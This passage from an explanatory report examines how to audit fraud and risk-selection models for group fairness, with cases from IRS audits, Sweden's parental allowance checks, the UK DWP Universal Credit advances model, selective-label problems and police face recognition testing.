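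The two targets lead to different kinds of error. The tax code caps each credit, and the largest possible EITC payment in 2014 was $6,143. The biggest overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, often because of strict rules about who lives with whom. Auditors found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers suggest that differences in marriage rates contribute to this gap, since an unmarried person generally cannot claim a partner's child even if they help support the child.

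Underreported business income has no such cap. A few EITC claimants earn a lot from a business but hide enough of it to appear eligible, and they are disproportionately non-Black. They owe so much that they fill the top of any ranking by unpaid tax, even though Black claimants underreport more across most of the range. Average rates in a random sample therefore can't establish how often a system should select each group.

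Early accounts of the research explained the gap somewhat differently. According to Stanford HAI (2023), the university's AI institute, the first working paper said that searching for any underreporting of at least $100 would select more Black taxpayers than searching for the largest amounts. The later version emphasizes the type of underreporting instead. It reports no sign that the actual disparity was caused by predicting whether someone had overclaimed a credit rather than how much.

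The target also doesn't explain the whole gap between Black and non-Black audit rates. The actual gap was 1.96 percentage points, but a perfect search for overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 points. Uneven prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs on a return, and these records more often lack the father's name for children claimed by Black taxpayers. An eligible father may therefore look suspicious because his name is missing.

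Changing the target would make audits more expensive. The IRS spends about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and about $23 to audit any other. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost, but with its existing staff the agency might have to audit fewer claimants.

### What the IRS did next

IRS Commissioner Werfel (2023) told members of Congress that the agency's internal work had validated the study's general results. He promised that the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on refundable credits, change how the software treats information about where children live, and pilot two new selection methods.

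The IRS division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report from TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS. A cut like this reduces the disparity among taxpayers as a whole, because so much of it comes from EITC audits, but it doesn't necessarily make selection among EITC claimants fairer. If the IRS had halved every claimant's chance of an audit in 2014, the rates would have been 1.50% for Black claimants and 0.52% for others, and the ratio would still have been 2.9.

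The new selection methods could change that ratio. In one pilot, which began in August 2024, the IRS looks for false business expenses, partly to test the study's conclusion about targets. But TIGTA found that the agency had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity and had no results yet. IRS officials said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, regardless of race. TIGTA could not determine how the agency would measure noncompliance by race among EITC claimants, which Elzayn and colleagues had done using the random audits.

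Since then the IRS has lost many of its auditors. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that new audits of individual returns dropped by 30% in a year. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reports that audits still fell overwhelmingly on those two groups. Neither report shows whether the racial gap has narrowed. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, made six recommendations to the IRS, including one to check the selection software for demographic bias. In 2026 the report's web page listed all six as open, although the latest updates dated from January 2025.

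### Sweden's parental allowance checks

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency could make a more direct comparison. In 2017 it investigated 1,047 people chosen at random and 5,082 chosen by a machine learning model, all for the same benefit, which compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The agency refused for years to give journalists information about its models, but Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained these results from its supervisory authority, the ISF.

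In the random sample, women made no more mistakes on their applications than men, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among people who had made no mistake, women were over 1.7 times as likely as men to be investigated. The model also selected people with a foreign background about 2.5 times as often as others, and people with below-median incomes or no university degree about three times as often as those with higher incomes or a degree. Each of these groups made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the mistakes in the random sample.

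Chance is unlikely to explain the result for women. The random sample contained roughly 590 women and 460 men. In the agency's random check for estimating fraud in the same benefit, about 20% of applications contained a mistake. At that rate, the margin of error on the difference between women and men is about 5 percentage points, so women's true mistake rate could be up to about 1.3 times men's. That is still too little to match how much more often the model selected women.

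Another possible defense of the model in the tax study is that women might be more common among the riskiest few applicants, even if they are no riskier on average. The model picked only about one applicant in 200. If this defense were correct, we would expect the model's flags on women to be right at least as often as its flags on men, but they were right slightly less often. Flags on the other groups (people with a foreign background, a lower income or no degree) were right more often than flags on their counterparts, so the model may have been responding to some real difference in risk.

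The ISF had already concluded in 2018 that the model did not provide equal treatment, but the agency disputed the ISF's methods. When the journalists showed the agency their own analysis, it did not challenge the results. It replied that its models were more accurate than random selection, but this pooled comparison does not address the finding about women. It also argued that a wrongful selection does people no harm, because a human investigator makes the final decision. But an investigation can be intrusive, and families may have to wait for money they are owed.

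The agency later designed a fairness test that made little use of the random sample. The test first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the model's selections. The group fails if its share doubles, halves or moves by more than 30 percentage points between the two. The agency then compares the group's share of the selections with its share of the selections that turned out to contain mistakes, allowing a difference of up to 10 points. Neither step measures how often the group made mistakes in the random sample.

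The limits are also very loose. Men were 44% of the random sample, so their share of selections could fall by half, to 22%, before they failed the first step and needed a further check. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only university graduates failed the first step, because their share had halved. They passed the second, so the agency's rules would have cleared the model for use. The agency confirmed that it uses this test and continued to defend machine learning as essential to its work against fraud. It would not release any results or more recent data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the disparities of 2017 persisted.

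### How many random cases are enough?

A sample can be large enough to show that a system beats chance and far too small to compare groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For two groups of equal size with error rates p₁ and p₂, it becomes

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

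The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell an error rate of 2% from one of 3%, an auditor needs

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,820 cases per group.

With 500 cases per group, the auditor would detect a difference between error rates of 2% and 3% only about 17% of the time, even though one rate is 50% higher than the other. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more cases. Telling 2% from 2.5%, a ratio at the upper limit of the four-fifths range, takes about 13,800 per group. Fewer cases are enough when errors are common, and telling 20% from 30% takes about 290 per group.

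By the same formula, if the housing system's hit rate is 22% and that of random selection is 10%, the city needs only about 145 checks of each kind to demonstrate the difference in a pooled comparison. An agency may therefore have strong evidence that its system works overall but almost none about how it treats a particular group.

The problem is worse for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of claimants, a simple random sample needs about 76,000 cases to include 3,820 of its members. Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately, which avoids most of the additional cases. But an agency can do this only if it knows who belongs to each group, and the IRS does not record race. In the Swedish case, the ISF supplied separate tables for gender, foreign background, income and education, so the journalists could not examine the treatment of women with a foreign background.

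### Who judges the cases

Random selection removes bias from the choice of whom to check, but not from the judgments that follow, which were also the weak point of Amsterdam's test. Suppose 10% of claims in each group of the housing example contain an error, and inspectors recognize 90% of the errors in group A but 60% of those in group B. A random sample would then show error rates of 9% and 6%. Group A would appear to make errors 1.5 times as often, so a system that flagged it 1.5 times as often would look fair.

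American tax audits show how this can happen. GAO reports that in ordinary audits, the IRS counts a case as a successful correction if the taxpayer never answers its letters. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to answer. Some of those who don't answer may have filed correct returns and then moved or misunderstood the notice. Any random check that treated silence in the same way would overstate the error rate of Black taxpayers.

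The comparison also depends on how fraud is defined. The Swedish agency estimated fraud by having caseworkers look for wrongly paid days in a random sample of applications. It labeled an application fraudulent if at least two days were wrong, without investigating whether the parent had meant to cheat. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports found that a threshold of four days would have reduced the figure to just over 6%.

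Even careful auditors miss some errors. When the IRS uses its random audits to estimate unpaid tax, it adds an allowance for these missed errors, and GAO notes that this nearly doubles the estimate. Comparisons between groups remain valid if auditors miss the same share of errors in each. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that uneven detection would distort their results, but they expect the effect to be small among EITC claimants because the known detection problems are concentrated among people with the highest incomes.

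### People whom no one can draw

A random sample can include only people on the list it is drawn from. The IRS's random audits cover people who filed a return, and the Swedish sample covers parents who applied for the allowance. When auditors cannot sample everyone a system affects, Singh and colleagues advise them to limit their conclusions to the population they sampled.

Earlier checks may be why some people are missing from the list. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. If years of excessive checks had led eligible members of one group to stop claiming, those people would no longer be on the list, and a random sample from it could not include them.

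## Does an equal hit rate across groups show that targeting is fair?

An agency without a random sample large enough to compare groups can still calculate a hit rate for each group from the results of the checks it chose to make. Auditors often take equal hit rates as a sign of fair targeting. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relied partly on hit rates when it assessed a fraud model in 2025, and it published enough figures for outsiders to work out some of what the method left out.

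### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind this check, known as the *outcome test*, in his work on mortgage lending. If a bank is prejudiced against a group, it will lend only to that group's safest applicants, so those borrowers should default less often than the bank's other customers. In searches and fraud checks, bias lowers the standard for selecting people instead of raising it. If officers search members of one group on weaker grounds, they will find contraband on them less often, so a low hit rate suggests bias against that group.

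The test is popular because it avoids a common objection to comparing search rates, that one group may have given officers more reason for suspicion. A researcher who knows the result of each search doesn't need to know what the officer saw beforehand. The test also allows for real differences between groups. If members of one group carry contraband twice as often as members of another, officers who apply the same standard to everyone may search the first group more and still find contraband in the same share of searches for both groups.

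### Why averages mislead

Becker's question is about the lowest risk at which an officer will search someone. A hit rate is an average over everyone above that threshold, including people far above it.

Suppose group A contains 100 people with a 10% chance of carrying contraband and 100 with a 50% chance. Group B contains 100 people at 10% and 100 at 30%. Everyone else in both groups poses almost no risk, and officers leave them alone. The hit rates then depend on where officers set the bar for each group:

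| Bar for group A | Bar for group B | Hit rate in group A | Hit rate in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% (60 of 200) | 30% (30 of 100) |
| 30% | 30% | 50% (50 of 100) | 30% (30 of 100) |
| 10% | 10% | 30% (60 of 200) | 20% (40 of 200) |

With a bar of 10% for group A and 30% for group B, the hit rates are equal, so the officers pass the outcome test. Yet they search 100 low-risk members of group A, finding nothing on 90 of them, and don't search 100 members of group B who pose the same risk. When the officers apply one bar to everybody, they fail the test and appear to be biased against group B.

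Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*, because the average depends on people well above the margin where the officer's decision could go either way. The legal scholar Ian Ayres discussed it in his work on police searches. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) showed in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that it can mislead researchers in practice. They studied 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina with a "threshold test", which uses search rates and hit rates together to estimate the bar and the spread of risk in each group. They found that officers generally applied a lower bar to Black and Hispanic drivers than to white ones. A weakness of the method is that researchers can't observe the spread of risk and must assume its shape.

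Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) defended equal hit rates as a test of fairness in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*. They argued that if officers find drugs more often on one type of driver, they search that type more, and those drivers respond by carrying drugs less often. This continues until every type that officers search is equally likely to be carrying drugs, and then the average risk equals the risk at the margin. The argument may hold for smugglers who know whom the police tend to stop. It is less convincing for a benefit office with a secret model, because claimants don't know which details raise their scores, and honest claimants can't respond by committing less fraud.

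### The Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who can't manage until their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25.

The department turned to machine learning after receiving many fraudulent requests. Its most senior official told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), that auditors had estimated the department received about 100,000 such requests over 18 months, worth £100–150 million. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* dates the model's use to May 2022. Developers trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. It estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to a member of staff,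 who approves or refuses payment.

In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares groups on two measures:

- *Risking disparity* compares selection rates, the share of each group's requests that the model referred.
- *Outcome disparity* compares hit rates, the share of each group's referrals that proved correct.

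For both measures, analysts calculated impact ratios against the group that made the most requests. They called a ratio "notable" only if it fell outside the four-fifths range of 0.80 to 1.25.

The department treated the two ratios as "consistent" if both were above 1 or both were below it. It took consistency as a sign of a "good" outcome, because consistent ratios suggested that the model was referring a group's requests in line with the amount of fraud among them. An inconsistent pair was a reason to look further and perhaps retrain the model.

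| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of hit rates | Department's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
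| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

All these differences were statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The figure of 49.24 comes from a small and unusual group, since most people over 66 cannot claim Universal Credit and those who can made up 0.1% of the requests analyzed. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, the model referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, because it can't refer more than 100% of any group.

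The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination, unfair treatment or detrimental impact on legitimate claimants" and kept the model in service. It also acknowledged that the model was less effective than expected for the older age groups, and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

### Where the department's rule departs from the outcome test

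The department's rule sounds like the outcome test, but for three of the eight groups the two give opposite answers.

The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and about the same share of referrals in each group were correct. This result passes the outcome test. It is also roughly what one would expect if non-UK nationals' requests were fraudulent about twice as often and the model applied the same threshold to everyone. The department nonetheless marked the result for action.

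Couples show the reverse. The model referred them 83% as often as single claimants, but those referrals were 24% as likely to be correct. For example, if 30% of referrals of single claimants were correct, about 7% of referrals of couples would be. Under the outcome test, this strongly suggests that the model refers couples on weaker grounds. The department took it as evidence that the model was working effectively, because both ratios were below 1. The department made the same judgment about people who had reported an illness, whose referrals were a little over half as likely to be correct as other people's.

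Multiplying a group's referral ratio by its hit-rate ratio gives its relative rate of correct referrals per request. For couples this is 0.83 × 0.24, or about 0.20. The model referred couples nearly as often as single claimants, but those referrals led to only a fifth as many refusals per request. For non-UK nationals the product is 2.20, close to their referral ratio of 2.27. If the aim is for referrals to match the fraud that staff find, the model came much closer for non-UK nationals than for couples. This calculation leaves out any fraud among requests the model did not refer.

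Infra-marginality could explain part of the low hit rate for couples. The model may apply the same bar to everyone, and more single claimants than couples may score far above it. But if the scores are accurate, every group's hit rate must be at least as high as the bar, so a 7% hit rate for couples would require a bar of 7% or lower.

The department could check this more easily than a police force could, because its model gives every request a score, while officers don't record their suspicion as a number. Analysts could take the requests that scored just above the threshold and compare how often staff refused them in each group. If couples' requests were fraudulent much less often than single claimants' requests with similar scores, the model would be overestimating the risk for couples. In the search example, the same comparison would separate the 10% and 50% risks combined in group A's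 average.

### Wrongful referrals

Honest applicants may care more about their chance of being checked unnecessarily than about the hit rate. Amsterdam's false positive share measures this chance by dividing the number of wrongful flags in a group by the number of people in the group. DWP did not report an equivalent, but readers can calculate one from its two ratios if they know the comparison group's hit rate.

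Let r be the share of the comparison group's requests that the model refers, and h the share of those referrals that are correct. Its wrongful referrals per request are then r × (1 − h). Let R be the ratio of referral rates and k the ratio of hit rates. The other group has a referral rate of R × r and a hit rate of k × h, so its wrongful referrals per request are R × r × (1 − k × h). Dividing the second result by the first removes r:

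ratio of wrongful referrals = R × (1 − k × h) / (1 − h)

If the hit rates are equal, k is 1 and the formula reduces to R. If a model with equal hit rates refers one group twice as often as another, it also wrongly refers that group twice as often, however accurate it is.

In each row below, h is the hit rate of that group's own comparison group. The 2025 assessment does not include h, so the ratios use four assumed values.

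| Group | h = 10% | h = 20% | h = 30% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.30 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

At a hit rate of 30%, the model wrongly refers people aged 16 to 24 about 1.5 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. This ratio stays above 1.25, the department's own limit for a notable disparity, unless the hit rate is higher than about 54%. The department nevertheless called the younger group's results consistent and planned no action on them. It did mark the results for non-UK nationals for action, and their ratio is about 2.3 at any hit rate.

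The result for couples depends much more on h. Their ratio is about 1.1 when h is 30%, but it exceeds 1 only if h is above about 21%. When h is 10%, the model wrongly refers couples less often than single claimants, even though its referrals of couples are much less likely to be correct. A group can have a low hit rate without facing many wrongful checks, and the reverse is also possible.

The hit rate also determines how many of the model's referrals were wrongful. Schofield told MPs that staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million. That implies about 16,000 wrongful referrals if 30% of all referrals were correct, or about 63,000 if 10% were. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, thinks these small savings raise doubts about whether the model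 is proportionate. Schofield answered that the department's wider improvements in fraud control had indirectly prevented much more fraud.

### What the department used its random sample for

DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rates as low-risk. It combines these with a random sample of high-risk requests and compares the combined sample with the model's referrals. This comparison is the basis for its claim that the model is 2.9 times more effective than random selection.

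The department says it mixed the samples "in equal proportions", but it is unclear what this means. If half the mixed sample were high-risk requests, those requests alone would give the sample half the model's hit rate, so the model could appear at most twice as effective as the sample. To get 2.9, analysts must have weighted the sample to match all requests, or "equal proportions" must mean that they drew the same fraction of high-risk and low-risk requests.

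If the sample does represent all requests, the ratio of 2.9 gives some indication of the missing hit rate. The department estimates that fraud and error account for between £0 and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances, or at most 7.5%. If a similar share of requests is fraudulent, the model's overall hit rate would be at most 2.9 × 7.5%, or about 22%. This estimate is rough because the 7.5% is a share of money rather than requests, and staff may refuse payment on weaker evidence than the official estimates require. Still, it suggests that the lower hit rates in the table are more realistic than 50%, which would put the couples' ratio close to 1.

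If the sample was large enough, the department could have used staff decisions on the low-risk requests to compare how much fraud the model missed in each group, but it did not publish such a comparison. Schofield also told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many requests for advances are fraudulent. It infers the amount of fraud from its wider statistics.

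### When is a referral "correct"?

All these figures depend on what the department counts as a correct referral. The department counts a referral as correct if a member of staff refuses payment, and wrongful if they approve it. Staff can refuse payment without a court, or even a later investigation, establishing fraud. The applicant may ask for another advance, and the underlying claim for Universal Credit can still succeed.

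Honest applicants whom staff refuse therefore count as successes for the model. If staff refuse honest members of one group more often, that group's hit rate will be too high. Suppose staff refuse 30% of referred UK nationals, all of them fraudulent, and 29% of referred non-UK nationals. The ratio of hit rates is 0.97, as in the assessment. But if staff had mistakenly refused a tenth of the honest non-UK nationals, perhaps because they found foreign documents hard to check, only about 21% of that group's referrals would be fraudulent. The true ratio would be 0.70, which the department would have called notable. The department has published no evidence of such errors, but it could not have detected them with its two measures.

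The same decisions also shape the model. DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the model learns from "historic Advances outcome data", which would include any mistaken refusals by earlier staff.

### The department's case

The department's main safeguard is that a person makes every decision. Staff do not see a risk score and are not told which referrals come from the model. They receive high-risk requests mixed with control cases, so they can't assume that a request in their queue is suspicious. This precaution is valuable because staff who knew which requests the model had flagged might defer to it and make its hit rate look better than it was. But it doesn't hide the applicant's details, so it can't prevent staff from treating an older applicant or a foreign national differently.

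The department also argues that a wrongful referral does little harm. When staff approve a request that the model flagged, the median delay is one day. Other fraud controls cause the same delay, while requests that no control flags usually go through on the same day. Until the department adopted its current controls, claimants had to attend an appointment in person to receive an advance, and bringing back checks on everyone would burden far more honest people.

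These are good reasons to think that the typical harm is small. But the median doesn't show how long the longest delays were, and those matter to people who need an advance for food or rent. The department did not break the delays down by group. Its figure covers only approved requests, so it also leaves out honest applicants whom staff refused.

The department also argues that a high rate of fraud among requests that give a certain age or nationality doesn't show that people of that age or nationality commit more fraud. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a false request may carry the details of a group to which the fraudster doesn't belong. This is a sensible caution against blaming a group, but the model still rates the group's honest members as more suspicious because fraudsters imitate them.

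### Characteristics that nobody measured

Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the assessment. The department asks claimants about characteristics such as ethnicity, but answering is optional, and it analyzes the answers only when at least 70% of people have responded. Fewer than 70% of the claimants whom the model referred had responded, so the department did not measure disparities by race, sex, religion or sexual orientation.

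The department was right to worry about missing answers, because people who don't answer may differ from those who answer. But it could have tried estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues did for tax audits. It would have needed a British equivalent of their voter records to judge how reliable the estimates were. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's warning that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

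The department also warned against treating nationality, illness or membership of a couple as stand-ins for protected characteristics. Its internal analysis of February 2024 had been less careful about this. The department released that analysis to the Public Law Project in December 2024 under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that it found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for "all the protected characteristics analysed", including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Officials had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly. The department had concluded, much as it would in 2025, that there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. The ratios it published in 2025 at least allowed outsiders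 to question that conclusion.

### Scrutiny since the assessment

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in the UK under the Brexit agreements, looked into complaints about the model and closed the matter in August 2026. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the department showed IMA staff information, some of it classified, which satisfied them that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that the model did not put these European citizens at any increased risk of disadvantage.

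Leaving nationality out of a model does not prevent a disparity by nationality, because other details of a request can be more common among foreign nationals. The department's analysis found that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. The department did not report figures for European citizens separately, so the IMA's conclusion could still be correct for the people it protects. The conclusion would also be easier to defend if a referral that ends in payment a day later does not count as a disadvantage. But outsiders can't check it, because the public statement contains no referral or hit rates for European citizens.

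In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic. In its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department gave none of these rates and said that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That statement may be accurate, because the advances model sends requests to staff for a check before payment.

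The department has begun to extend machine learning to people who already receive Universal Credit. In November 2026 it was testing a model in live use to choose which claims staff should review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again promised that staff would make all the decisions. In its existing programme, Targeted Case Review, 20% of reviewed claims proved incorrect in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The department had expected a hit rate of 24%.

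At that hit rate, 80 of every 100 reviews involve a correct claim. If the new model raised the hit rate to 30% in every group but selected one group twice as often as another, 70 of every 100 reviews would still involve a correct claim, and the first group would face twice as many needless reviews per claim as the other. The department could still truthfully report equal hit rates and a more accurate model.

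## What happens when the training database over-represents some people and leaves others out?

DWP could calculate hit rates for its advances model because staff checked the requests the model referred. For most other requests, nobody knows whether they were fraudulent. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, in which a database contains outcomes only for people whom someone chose to investigate, hire, admit or release.

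Lakkaraju and colleagues studied the problem in 2017 using bail decisions. A court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. A developer therefore has to train a bail model on released defendants, and an auditor who tests it on the same records can't check its predictions for the defendants whom judges kept in jail.

Leaving jailed defendants out of the database would do little harm if judges released people at random, but judges often know things that the database lacks. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors makes evaluations misleading. For example, judges might release young burglars whose families come to court and jail those who come alone. Young burglars would then appear to return for trial reliably, but the records would cover only those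 with family support.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing judges. If a court assigns cases at random, a judge who releases 90% of defendants and one who releases 60% see similar people. Researchers can take the defendants the lenient judge released and use the model to choose which of them to jail, until only 60% of the original group remain free. They can then compare the model's results with the strict judge's, because they know how everyone the lenient judge released behaved.

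The method can't cover defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if human decision-makers always screen out a certain kind of person, such people never appear in the labeled data, so nobody can measure a model's accuracy on them. Child protection hotlines have this problem because an agency learns the outcomes only of the calls its staff pursue. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated such a hotline and found that models trained only on the outcomes of pursued calls performed worse on the full set of calls than models trained on every outcome.

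### Needs that nobody recorded

A hypothetical city uses a system to find older residents who need help at home. Groups A and B each have 100 obvious needs, such as an inability to walk, and 100 hidden ones, such as early dementia in someone who lives alone. Doctors have recorded both kinds in group A. People in group B rarely see a doctor, so the records contain only their obvious needs.

| | Group A | Group B |
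|---|---|---|
| Obvious needs the system finds | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Hidden needs the system finds | 60 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Share of all needs found | 75% (150 of 200) | 50% (100 of 200) |
| Share of recorded needs found | 75% (150 of 200) | 75% (75 of 100) |

The system works worse for group B on both kinds of need, but the auditor sees only the last row and reports that it works equally well for both groups. The figures in that row match because the auditor tests the system on easy and hard cases in group A but only on easy ones in group B.

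The missing entries can also make the system look too generous to group B. If the city treats a blank record as "no need", the 25 people in group B whose hidden needs the system found count as false alarms. Suppose the system also flags 50 people in each group who need no help. In group B, 67% of the people flagged need help (100 of 150), but only 50% are recorded as needing it (75 of 150), compared with 75% in group A. An official who trusted the recorded figures might raise the threshold for group B and leave even more of its needs unmet.

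Collecting more records with the same omissions would not help. An auditor who knew that group B had 100 unrecorded needs, but nothing else about them, could only place the system's true detection rate between 37.5% (if it found none of them) and 87.5% (if it found all of them). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for certain measures of fairness and accuracy. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that past selection depended only on recorded facts and that every kind of person had some chance of selection. A random check of residents would make these assumptions unnecessary.

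### Why equalizing error rates may not be enough

A developer who finds unequal error rates can try to remove them. One common method gives each group its own threshold, so that the system approves the same share of deserving people in every group (Hardt and colleagues, 2016). *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows how this adjustment can fail if the developer sets the thresholds using records that leave some people out.

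Consider a lender that knows who repaid only among its past borrowers. For each group, let M be the share of creditworthy people *in the records* whom the model would wrongly refuse, and let N be the same share among *all* creditworthy applicants. The difference Δ = M − N measures how far the records mislead the lender about that group. The true approval rate for creditworthy people is 1 − N, which equals 1 − M + Δ. Once the lender has made M equal in both groups, those terms cancel:

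approval rate for creditworthy A − approval rate for creditworthy B = Δ(A) − Δ(B)

In the example of older residents, the system misses 25% of group A's recorded needs and 25% of all its needs, so Δ(A) is zero. It misses 25% of group B's recorded needs but 50% of all its needs, so Δ(B) is −25 percentage points. The formula gives a gap of 25 points, which is the difference between the true detection rates of 75% for group A and 50% for group B.

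Selective records don't always produce unfairness. If they are equally misleading about both groups, the gap is zero. Kallus and Zhou's condition for unfairness is that earlier decision-makers gave one group more "benefit of the doubt". Suppose lenders approved people in group A with middling scores but only the strongest applicants in group B. The borrowers from group B will then have unusually high scores, so the lender can set a high threshold that still admits most of them and appear fair, while refusing many ordinary creditworthy applicants from group B.

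The same group therefore remains at a disadvantage after the adjustment. Kallus and Zhou proved this for cases where Δ(A) exceeds Δ(B) throughout the range containing both thresholds. If earlier lenders had been more lenient toward group B, the remaining unfairness would fall on group A instead.

Kallus and Zhou also offer a correction for developers who have some data about people outside the records. If lenders approved one in four applicants with a certain profile, the developer can count each of those borrowers four times. This works only if past decisions depended on recorded facts alone. They note that it could fail if some applicants took a loan elsewhere and their ability to do so was related to their creditworthiness. It also can't restore a profile that lenders always refused, because the records contain no borrowers with that profile to count more heavily.

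### New York police stops

Kallus and Zhou applied their analysis to New York's "stop, question and frisk" policy. They trained a model on records of people whom officers had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, to predict whether a search would find one. They then adjusted the model so that it wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group in the police records. Finally, they reweighted the records by precinct and race to match the city's population.

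| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, police records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, estimate for the city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

They also tried a stricter adjustment that equalized the share of armed people the model missed as well. Across the city, it would still have wrongly targeted 15% of innocent white people and 17–22% of innocent people in the other groups. It would also have missed 22% of armed white people but only 12% of armed white Hispanic people.

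The estimates for the city rest on a strong assumption, because nobody searched a representative sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resembled everyone else in the other recorded details. Those details include the officers' reasons for suspicion, and most pedestrians give officers no such reason. The percentages are better read as an illustration of how an adjustment can fail than as a forecast for New York. Kallus and Zhou's mathematical result doesn't depend on these percentages.

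### Three sets of faces

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers train the software on one set of faces, testers check it on another, and police use it to search a third. An imbalance has a different effect in each:

- **Training images.** If the developers had few faces from one group, the software may be worse at telling people in that group apart, and so give high scores to pairs of strangers.
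- **Test images.** If the testers also have few faces from that group, its errors barely affect the overall error rate, and the testers may not notice them.
- **Search database or watchlist.** If police hold photos of a larger share of one group, they will find and stop more of its members, even with software that is equally accurate for everyone.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The government published the results in December 2025. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million custody images, photos of people detained at police stations. Police search it about 25,000 times a month, usually with a picture of an unknown suspect from a security camera, phone or doorbell.

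The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes tests using photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. When the database included another photo of the volunteer, the software ranked that photo first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The testers then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photos they had left out of the database, so that any match would be false.

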